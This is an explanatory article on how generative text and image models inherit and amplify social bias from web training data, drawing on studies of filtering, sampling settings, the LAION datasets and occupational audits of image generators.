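# Bias Inherited from Training Data in Generative AI: Harms, Privacy, Security and Policy

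## How web data shapes what a generative model produces

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or code by sampling from patterns learned from examples, which make up its training corpus. For the large models in common use, most of the corpus comes from the public web, where automated programs copy billions of pages and pictures that no one will check individually. Web material over-represents some groups and leaves others out, and it contains prejudices, private details and bad practices as well as useful content. Inherited bias is an unintended, systematic skew in a model's outputs that comes from this corpus.

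Every user encounters inherited bias in ordinary use of a model, without anyone intending it. Measures that stop people from deliberately using a model to cause harm therefore do little to reduce this bias.

Researchers raised the problem well before chatbots became popular. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words. In these embeddings, gender-neutral job titles sat closer to one gender than to the other. In 2021, Bender and colleagues warned about ever larger language models and the web text behind them in the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) credits that paper with an early caution that filtering such text can suppress what marginalised people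 write.

### Crawling and filtering

Building a corpus begins with a crawler, a program that saves a web page and follows its links to others. Most developers of language models draw at least partly on the same material as Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the archive's monthly snapshots are partial samples, built from a list of starting addresses that was first crowdsourced in 2008. The archive cannot include conversations that never went online. Someone who posts every day contributes far more text than someone who posts once a year, and people who are offline appear only as others describe them.

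The regional imbalance in the result is hard to measure because web pages seldom record where their authors live. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used the web addresses of 30.9 billion documents in two open text corpora and could assign a region to only 25.61% of them. Coverage differed more than a hundredfold between regions. The gaps are wider still between individual combinations of language and country, with 1.33 billion documents for British English and 546 for Chichewa in Malawi. An address is weak evidence about an author, since a Kenyan newspaper may well use a .com domain, and Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against reading the labels as facts about people. Even so, it would take a great deal of mislabelling to produce a gap of that size.

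An image corpus needs text to go with its pictures, and this usually comes from alt text, the short description that a web page supplies for screen readers and for when an image fails to load. Its quality is poor. Hong and colleagues report that 22.1% of home-page images on the million most popular websites have no alt text, and that many site owners write it to rank higher in search results.

Raw web crawls contain a lot of rubbish, so developers filter out most of the text. The data for one open language model, *Apertus* (2025), includes two versions of an "educational" web corpus that keep roughly 33% and 10% of the original. The filters are usually small models that score each page, often by how closely it resembles a trusted sample such as Wikipedia. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a filter like the one used for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI,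 on articles from American high-school newspapers, which could be matched to local demographic data. Although it was not designed to sort writing by wealth, the filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools, from cities, and from areas with better-educated residents and more expensive houses.

Filters for images have similar side effects. Hong and colleagues re-ran a standard one on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, a research dataset. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match, and keeps the best-scoring 30%. In a subsample, face-analysis software found about 11,000 images with exactly one face. Faces it labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The male share rose from about 59% to about 62%, a modest change that widened an existing gap. Captions with words such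 as "lesbian" or "transgender" also survived less often than captions with other identity words. The gender labels are the software's guesses, and poorer alt text on certain websites may partly explain the filter's effects, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out at this scale.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the long stage in which a model learns to predict the corpus. A language model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Both kinds of training reward predictions that match the corpus, so what a model produces depends heavily on co-occurrence, or how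 often two things appear together.

Captions also affect what a model learns, because people tend to mention what they find unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined the training captions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Captions stated the gender for 68% of pictures of female mechanics, but for only 30% of pictures of male mechanics. Among captions that say "mechanic" without stating a gender, the share of pictures showing men is therefore even higher than among all the pictures of mechanics. Users typically leave out the gender in their prompts too.

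A second skew can enter through the text encoder, the component that turns a user's prompt into numbers. Developers often reuse an encoder from an earlier project, which trained it on its own web data. Smith and colleagues point out that if the encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, it narrows the range of possible images before image generation starts.

During pretraining, a model can also store particular items, such as a home address or a passage of somebody's code, closely enough to reproduce them. This is called memorisation. Unlike a skew, which shows only across many outputs, memorisation can show in a single output, and one reproduced address is enough to harm the person who lives there.

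### Post-training

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. To make it useful, developers tune it further with example answers and with ratings from people who compare answers. This step, called post-training, brings the raters' tastes into the model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one of these tastes is a preference for the familiar. From a public set of ratings, they took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and raters judged them equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability. They model the rating as the answer's real quality plus α times the logarithm of that probability, and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model is used.

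Developers tune the model toward high ratings, with a penalty of strength β that keeps it close to its pretrained state. In the ideal solution, among answers of equal quality, an answer's tuned probability is proportional to its pretrained probability raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. When α is above zero, γ is above one, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) adds that where people disagree, a model narrowed in this way reflects only part of the range of human views.

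Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, found that tuning image generators on human preferences can also make the people, styles and layouts in their pictures look alike. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some language models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than humans do.

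### Sampling

A trained model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and a separate procedure uses them to draw an output. Suppose 70% of the engineers in a corpus are men and a model has learned this proportion exactly. Faithful sampling draws each output in proportion to its learned probability, so 70% of the engineers it produces are men.

Many systems sharpen the probabilities first, because the likeliest outputs tend to look cleaner and more sensible. The usual control is the temperature, T:

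p_T(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/T)

Here p(x) is the learned probability of output x, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probability for men becomes 0.7² = 0.49 and the probability for women becomes 0.3² = 0.09. After rescaling, men's share is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

Both runs use the same corpus and model. The 70% is inherited from the corpus. The further 14 points are bias amplification, which means that the outputs are more skewed than a stated reference distribution, in this case the corpus. Returning the temperature to 1 removes only these 14 points. If the corpus had held equal numbers of men and women, the formula would give 50% at every temperature, because sharpening only enlarges an existing majority. Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature because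 γ enters the formula just as 1/T does, so a tuned model with γ = 2 would give 84% even at T = 1.

This arithmetic treats "man" and "woman" as the only two possible outputs. Real outputs are whole texts or pictures, and sharpening their probabilities can instead favor the less common group. Suppose seven kinds of picture make up the men's 70%, at 10% each, while a single kind makes up the women's 30%. Squaring each probability gives men a total of 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 and women 0.09, so women become a majority of 56%. One therefore has to measure whether a given system amplifies a skew.

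Image generators have their own control, the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes its effect as approximately sharpening: probability concentrates on the most common kinds of picture for a prompt, and rare kinds disappear. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this to split the total bias into model bias and guidance bias. Model bias is the distance between the target and what the model produces at a reference setting. Guidance bias is any shift that appears when the user moves the scale away from that setting.

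Researchers generated portraits for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, a recent image generator, changing only the guidance scale produced an average gap of 15.9 percentage points between the highest and lowest shares of women for an occupation. In a related test with 25 occupations and four wordings of the prompt, stronger guidance raised the share of men in 96.2% of cases for jobs held mostly by men, but raised the share of women in only 39.6% of cases for jobs held mostly by women. The simple two-output formula predicts the same behaviour for both groups of jobs.

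In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) used small datasets with a known, built-in skew and found that the same trained model could produce outputs less skewed than the data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance. A measurement of a model's bias therefore means little without the sampling settings used. Bias that remains at a neutral setting does not necessarily come from the data either. Showing that it does requires a comparison with the training corpus itself, as researchers have made for the LAION-400M image dataset.

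### Biased compared with what?

Measuring bias, including amplification, requires a reference distribution to compare the outputs with. This could be the distribution in the corpus, the real workforce or equal shares for every group. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice explicit by defining the fairness gap as |ρ − ρ*|, where ρ is a group's measured share of the outputs and ρ* is a reference that the auditor fixes beforehand, such as one half.

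The table compares the imaginary engineers with three references. The workforce is also imaginary, and 85% of its engineers are men. The last three columns give the difference in percentage points.

| Temperature | Men in the output | Compared with the corpus (70%) | Compared with equal shares (50%) | Compared with the workforce (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 60% | −10 | +10 | −25 |
| T = 1 | 70% | 0 | +20 | −15 |
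| T = 0.5 | 84% | +14 | +34 | −1 |

Faithful sampling matches the corpus, but it overrepresents men compared with equal shares and women compared with the workforce. The sharpened output exaggerates the corpus's lean toward men and comes within a percentage point of the workforce share. Measurement cannot determine which comparison matters. Smith and colleagues found that some published studies of image generators use equal shares as the target and others use workforce statistics, which makes the studies' headline numbers hard to compare.

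How much a model appears to amplify bias depends on which training images its output is compared with. Seshadri and colleagues found that about 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion drew were women, against 25% in the training images whose captions mention engineers. But their prompts named no gender, and among training images whose captions also named none, women were again about 10%. Over 62 occupations, the average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 4.35, about a third of the first estimate, once they compared prompts with captions of similar wording and no stated gender. Smith and colleagues, in their entry on amplification, give the drop from 25% to 10% as the example and leave out the comparison with captions that name no gender.

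### Kinds of harm

A skew in a model can cause representational or allocative harm. Representational harm means depicting a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or incomplete way, or leaving it out. A picture generator that almost never shows a woman as an engineer does this harm even if nobody loses a job over it. Allocative harm means distributing jobs, loans, services or other goods unfairly between groups. The same association between engineers and men causes allocative harm when it affects how a tool ranks job applicants.

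Bias can also be overt or covert. Overt bias appears when a text names a group, as when a model completes a sentence about a religion with an insult. Covert bias is harder to see because the text only signals the group, for example through dialect. Researchers isolate it by holding the content fixed. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) gave models the same Wikipedia texts in standard German and in dialect, and the models judged the writers differently. The difference was about the same size for biography and geography articles, which suggests that the dialect itself caused it.

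Developers have had more success against overt bias than covert bias, since a rater or a filter can recognise an insult. The same measures may make covert bias worse. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that filters disproportionately flag text by or about minorities as harmful. Once developers discard that text, the model has less writing in minority dialects to learn from.

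## Tracing bias from the LAION-400M dataset into image models

Most claims that a model took a bias from its training data rest on a similarity between the model's bias and bias in web data. A proper comparison requires both the corpus and a model trained on it. Most companies keep their corpora secret, but LAION-400M is open. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2021 as a list of about 400 million image addresses with their alt text, drawn from Common Crawl. The open-source project OpenCLIP has since trained public versions of CLIP on it. Image generators often use CLIP's text encoder, so a bias in CLIP can spread to them even though CLIP does not generate images itself.

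LAION-400M came with no record of who appears in its pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) created one for the whole dataset in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* and compared it with the behaviour of models. Their comparison is the most direct evidence so far that skews in web data carry over into image models.

### Labelling 200 million people

LAION distributes links to images, and some links stop working over time. Girrbach and colleagues therefore used a copy they collected in September 2022, which contains 375.7 million image-text pairs, or 90.7% of the original. They used an object detector, YOLO11, to draw a box around each person it found, which produced 276.8 million boxes. They set the detector to be permissive so that it would miss few people. An annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were boxed correctly, 10% had a box around something that was not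 a person, and 7.5% were missing a box for someone.

Many of the boxes were tiny. Tests on shrunken images showed that automatic gender labels do not reliably match human labels when a side is shorter than 30 pixels, so the researchers dropped all such boxes. That left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

To label gender, they first used three multimodal models (language models that also accept images) to classify three million boxes as showing a man, a woman, both, or nobody whose gender was clear. They kept 25,000 examples of each label, nearly all of them cases where the three models agreed, and used most of these to train a small, fast classifier for the rest of the dataset. The classifier scored 97.2% on examples held back from training, but this overstates its accuracy because the test labels also came from the models and most of the hard cases had been removed. It scored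 95% and 90% on two datasets labeled by humans.

Race was harder to classify. The researchers used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each category, they collected a million boxes from images whose alt text contained a matching country name or identity word, and kept a box only if all three models assigned it to that category. They kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The resulting classifier correctly classified about 87% of the held-back examples.

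Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. Girrbach and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected from chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For race, the average was 0.638 between the classifier and the annotators, and 0.654 between the two annotators. Neither level of agreement is high, but the classifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. For gender, the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women. They differed over which pictures were too unclear to label, since the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

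All these labels record how a person looks to an observer, not how that person identifies, and the gender labels include no non-binary category.

### Who is in the pictures, and beside what words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women; the rest are mixed or unclear. Men make up roughly 55% of the boxes labeled as either men or women. White people account for about 28% of all boxes, around four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, so White people make up a majority of the boxes that have one. Their true share may be higher still, because in tests the classifier marked White people as "unclear" more often than other groups.

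*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) found similar proportions in LAION-5B, a larger successor with billions of pairs. The researchers sampled about a million addresses and analysed the 79,902 usable faces they could retrieve. One face classifier put the share of men at 57 to 61% and another at over 70%. Both put the White share between 50 and 60%. These standard tools differed by ten points or more on the share of men, so none of these shares should be read too precisely, though all of them lean the same way. Women were over-represented among people under 30 according to one classifier and under 40 according to the other, and men were over-represented among older people.

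Stereotypes depend on the words that accompany each group, so head counts measure them poorly. Girrbach and colleagues collected all images whose alt text contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the full dataset. Men appeared 57% more often than expected and Black people 51% more often. People labelled Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often, or about three times as often as expected. Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were between 13% and 20% above expectation, while White and East Asian people were 22% below.

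The word list is broad, containing "thief" and "terrorist" but also "acquittal", "warrant" and "battery". A caption that mentions an arrest may accompany a picture of the police officer, and "battery" may refer to a phone. The figure for Middle Eastern people has a further weakness, because the classifier learned that category from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria. Many of these are probably news photographs, so the classifier may partly recognise the look of a news report. The association can still do harm in training, because the model receives the same word with the same kind of picture whatever the reason.

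The tone of the captions follows a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues scored it with VADER, a tool that adds up the positive and negative words in a sentence. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions of any racial group, at 40%. Trained sentiment classifiers showed the same pattern.

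The researchers also had a model write a new description of each person and looked for topics that were unusually common for each group. These included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets and food for Southeast Asians. The topics for White people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which could apply to anyone, and the researchers take this as a sign that the dataset treats White people as the default. The method is noisy. It also linked Southeast Asians to the programming language Java, because it shares its name with the island, and Black women to volcanic eruptions, for no known reason.

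### Predicting a model's bias from the data

With labels for the entire dataset, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether a word's bias in the data predicts its bias in a model. They tested "social categories" such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", keeping only words that appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M. This left 2,261 words from an earlier study of online image search and 356 from So-B-IT, a list of potentially biased terms in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024).

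For each category c, they took the images whose alt text contains the word and which show only women or only men. The data's lean is the share of women:

x(c) = women-only images / (women-only images + men-only images)

CLIP turns texts and pictures into lists of numbers and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. To find CLIP's lean, the researchers measured how similar the word is to a set of pictures of women and to a set of pictures of men, and took the standardised difference:

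d(c) = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation over all the pictures

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers measured gender bias as the share of women in generated pictures. They gave two early versions, 1.1 and 1.4, prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and generated images until they had 100 showing exactly one person of recognisable gender, or stopped after 500 attempts. Many earlier studies compared generated pictures of occupations with labour statistics, and those that counted training images, such as the one by Seshadri and colleagues, covered only pictures related to occupations.

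The last step was to fit a straight line, y = a + b·x, that predicts the model's lean y from the data's lean x. The quality of the fit is R², the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variation left over after the fit) / (total variation)

For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the pictures of men and women came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other collections. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The paper's headline claim that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias comes from these results. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models but was weaker for the So-B-IT words, many of which are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

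### What the fit can and cannot prove

A high R² means that the model ranks the categories, and spaces them relative to one another, much as the data does. It does not mean that 60 to 70% of the bias comes from the data and the model adds the rest. For example, women might make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the training pictures for three jobs, while a generator draws women 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The line y = 2x − 0.5 passes through all three points, so R² is 1, although the generator severely exaggerates the skew. R² is also 1 if a generator draws 20 percentage points fewer women than the data for every job, because the constant a absorbs the shift. Researchers have to read amplification from the slope and the constant, or measure it directly.

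For the same reason, the fit does not test another suggestion by Girrbach and colleagues, that the surplus of men in the dataset explains why CLIP treats men as the default gender. The suggestion is plausible, but the fit's constant term would absorb a general tilt toward men.

A correlation also does not establish a cause. Sailors are mostly men in the world, in web photographs and in many other places from which a model could have learned the association. Stable Diffusion's developers trained versions 1.1 and 1.4 on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues used the smaller dataset as a stand-in because they expected it to resemble the larger one, and it predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as it predicted CLIP's. Evidently, a dataset can predict a model's bias even if the model was not trained on it, as long as it and the training data reflect the same web.

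The causal reading is nevertheless the best one for the CLIP models. They were trained on LAION-400M, and training moved the numerical representations of paired pictures and captions closer together, so one would expect them to absorb co-occurrence. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) tested model size, architecture, dataset and dataset size as possible predictors of bias in CLIP models, and found that the dataset predicted it best. The missing test is to rebalance the pictures for some words, leave the others alone, retrain CLIP from scratch, and see whether bias changes only for the altered words. Girrbach and colleagues recommend experiments with rebalanced data, especially for race. Their attempt to trace racial bias was inconclusive because too few of the words appear often enough with people who are not White.

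Indirect association could account for some of the variation that the line misses. If "stethoscope" often appears in captions with "nurse", and "nurse" with pictures of women, a model may connect stethoscopes with women even where no woman is in the picture. Curvature explains little, since more flexible curves raised R² by only one to three points. Some of the remainder must be measurement error, because a share estimated from 100 generated pictures has a standard error of up to five points, before counting labeling mistakes.

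Seshadri and colleagues found a mismatch between captions that state a gender and prompts that do not. This mismatch probably matters too, so a count restricted to captions without gender words might better predict the model's output. Finally, Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI trained on its own unpublished data, and LAION's statistics describe that data only to the extent that the two datasets are similar.

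The strength of the link also depends on the kind of skew. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite earlier work on facial expression recognition, in which unequal numbers of men and women affected the trained models only modestly, while associations between gender and particular expressions affected them strongly. Adding pictures of women until the totals match may therefore do little to reduce bias if the new pictures repeat the old associations.

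### Does more data help?

A larger dataset does not average out a prejudice shared by many web pages, though it may average out random errors in individual captions. Some developers have cited this averaging to argue that scale makes careful selection unnecessary, but collecting more pages can also mean accepting worse ones.

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.3 billion image-text pairs. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, targeted at a group or person, or aggressive. The share of captions with a probability above one half was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B.

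The paper's abstract gives the increase as "nearly 12%". This figure is deliberately cautious because it compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. The estimates themselves differ by about 15%. The rate rose only from 3.0 to 3.4 flagged captions per thousand, but the larger dataset is big enough that this means roughly eight million flagged captions, compared with 1.2 million in LAION-400M.

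When LAION expanded the dataset, it also lowered the minimum CLIP score for including a pair, from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible explanation, so their audit shows that this expansion brought in worse text, but not whether expanding at the old threshold would have done the same. The detector is also fallible. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call merely partisan. Regardless of how the datasets compare, removing the images that LAION's score flags as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe still left hateful captions beside inoffensive pictures.

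The effect on models is more dramatic and harder to interpret. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested OpenCLIP models of identical design, with versions trained on each dataset. They used the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardised portraits of 597 people with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The people pictured had stated their own race and gender from a short list. For each face, the model had to choose the best match among eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. All but the first came from OpenAI's test of the original CLIP.

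The table gives the percentage of men whom each model labelled "criminal", first with LAION-400M and then with LAION-2B as training data.

| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (150 million parameters) | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B-32 (151 million parameters) | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (428 million parameters) | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

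In the large model, the share rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. The abstract writes these increases as "65%" and "69%", which understates them, since the rate for Black men became six times as high. In the two small models, the share fell for every group of men, though from extremely high levels. The large-model result comes from a single design, because only ViT-L-14 was available in both versions at that size.

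Much of the rise in the large model came from one derogatory label replacing another. In one comparison of the two versions, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by 65, and the share labelled "human being" hardly changed. For White women, by contrast, "human being" fell by 56 points. An earlier version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), found that the share of all faces the large model labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. With the same change of data, the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who checked only that test would have seen an improvement.

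Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or prompt wording could reverse the results, and that training details such as the number of passes through the data also varied. The direction of the scaling effect is therefore uncertain. But Black men received the label "criminal" most often in all six versions in the table, so five times as much data did not remove that disparity in any of the three designs. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) bases its conclusion on a much wider collection of more than 190 OpenCLIP models and 24 training datasets.

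### When generated material returns to the corpus

New web crawls increasingly contain the output of earlier models, which could create a feedback loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists two separate risks of such a loop: model collapse, in which successive models lose the rarer parts of the original data, and bias amplification.

Amplification could build up from one model to the next. In the earlier example of the engineers, a temperature of 0.5 turned 70% men into 84%. If a new model trains only on those outputs, the same temperature gives 97%, and the generation after that gives 99.9%. If half of every new corpus is still the original data, the amplification is limited, but only weakly in this case. It levels off with about 83% men in the corpus and 96% in the output.

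Unlike the LAION regression, experiments on this question let researchers change the corpus and retrain. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on the previous one's output. Quality declined over the generations, and unusual content disappeared first. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor. Such a process puts any group that appears rarely in a corpus at risk, even if no single model is biased toward the majority.

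In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Tianwei Chen, Yusuke Hirota and colleagues tested whether training on generated images makes later models more socially biased. They gradually replaced the photographs in two captioned datasets with Stable Diffusion images, and trained CLIP and captioning models on the mixtures. Bias did not rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. They suggest that the original photographs were already biased, so replacing them added less bias, and that the generator's blurry faces may have given the new models fewer cues about gender and race. If the second explanation is right, this effect will weaken as generators produce clearer faces.

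## How image generators portray occupations

Anyone can test an image generator for skew, even if the company keeps its training data secret, by entering the prompt "a photo of a [job]" many times and counting who appears. The count measures any skew in the output but does not identify its cause, and researchers disagree about how much of the skew comes from the training data and how much the generator adds.

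### The first audits

Two teams established the method in 2023. Luccioni and colleagues tested several generators on about 150 occupations and found that men and White people dominated the images. Bianchi and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of ten occupations, and found that it portrayed several of the best-paid professions as White.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) describes how Bianchi and colleagues labelled their images. Bianchi's team averaged CLIP's numerical representations of real portraits for each of five groups (men, women, White, Black and Asian people), then gave each generated image the label of the group whose average was closest. Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP, so a bias in CLIP could affect both the pictures and the labels.

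In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), Naik and Nushi avoided this problem by having three people label each image, and compared the results with US labour statistics. Smith and colleagues report that only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the real workforce. White people were sometimes under-represented, by more than 50% among childcare workers and housekeepers.

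AlDahoul and colleagues found a similar pattern when they generated 10,000 images for each of 32 occupations with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. White was the most common race in 21 of the 25 occupations in their main analysis, but most of the cleaners and security guards were Black. Race in these images partly follows job status, and an overall percentage of White people would not show this.

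### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested whether gender bias fades as models improve. The researchers chose 20 occupations and wrote five gender-neutral prompts for each, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". They generated 20 images per prompt with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, for a total of 8,000. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of the images as men.

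They then compared women's share of the images for each job with women's share of US workers in that job in 2023, using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Ten of the jobs, such as engineer and pilot, are historically male, and ten, such as nurse and librarian, are historically female. Women's share of workers averages almost exactly 50% across the 20 jobs, so images that matched the workforce would show about as many women as men.

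The table lists the versions in order of release. The two middle columns give the average gap from the workforce in percentage points, and a negative number means a smaller share of women than in the workforce. The last column gives the average distance from an equal split, regardless of which gender is in the majority.

| Version | Men in the images | Gap, all 20 jobs | Gap, historically female jobs | Distance from 50% |
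|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | −41.1 | 28.9 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | −39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 | −45.9 | 32.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | −26.0 | 29.1 |

Women are under-represented by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. The abstract gives the range as 20 to 46, but the 46 applies only to historically female jobs as drawn by SDXL, the third version. SDXL is the worst on every measure in the table. Women make up 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of those SDXL drew. Across all four versions, men made up 57.6% of the people drawn even in historically female jobs.

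SD 3 Medium did better, almost entirely because it drew more women in historically female jobs. In historically male jobs, men's share was around 95% in every version. Among pilots, it rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98% in SD 3 Medium, although 9% of real pilots are women.

Whether the newest version is fairer than the oldest depends on the reference distribution. SD 3 Medium is closer than SD 1.5 to the real workforce, but no closer to equal shares. The real workforce would score about 31 in the last column, because most of these jobs are lopsided.

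The study's labels may be unreliable. DeepFace, which produced them, learned mainly from real photographs, and the only check was one author's review of 50 images, of which 48 matched. A sample this small is consistent with an error rate of about 1% to 13%. Labelling errors could shift the results for individual jobs, but they would explain the overall result only if DeepFace had mistaken women for men in about a quarter of all the images.

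Some of the job categories are ambiguous. Gupta and Brown use 46% as the share of women among cleaners, an average of janitors (about 29% women) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Women made up 8 to 20% of the cleaners the models drew, below their share in either job. "Scientist" is harder to judge. Women make up 48% of the broad category but about 20% of physicists, and they made up 1 to 18% of the scientists the models drew.

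The reported 95% confidence interval for the overall share of men, 75.1% to 78.7%, is not centred on the estimate of 76.4%. The usual formula gives about 75.5% to 77.3%. The error does not change the conclusion. Neither interval accounts for labelling errors or the choice of jobs.

Gupta and Brown have weaker evidence for their finding that newer versions are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of men's share across the five prompts rose from 9.6 points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium, but each share comes from only 20 images. With samples that small, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points if the true share is 50%, but only about 5 points if it is 95%. A version that draws a more even mix of men and women will therefore look more sensitive to wording even if it is not.

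### Commercial and newer systems

Gupta and Brown also tested GPT-image-1, a commercial generator from OpenAI, on five of the jobs, with 20 images per job. Men made up 70% of its images on average, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion versions. They report an overall figure of 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 images. The margin of error for most single jobs is about 20 points, so the test is only weak evidence that the commercial system is less skewed.

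*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested two later systems, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, on a much larger scale. The prompts deliberately left out occupations. Each system received four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each, for a total of 3,200 images. DeepFace again labeled the gender of the people shown. The table gives the percentage of men.

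| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four prompts | 70.6 | 6.3 |

The two systems have opposite defaults, and changing one word of the prompt reverses the majority in GPT Image 1.5. A modern image generator therefore does not have to draw mostly men. However, these results are not enough to predict how the systems portray occupations, because a system that draws a woman for "a person" may still draw a man for "an engineer". The results also apply to whole products rather than to the models alone, since a company can rewrite a user's prompt before the model receives it.

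The systems produced similar results on race. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the people White, and none of Gemini's 1,600 images as Black. The White label covers a wide range of appearances. Balestrio also measured skin colour directly and found that Gemini's people had darker skin on average than GPT's, partly because Gemini often drew women with blush or other warm-toned make-up.

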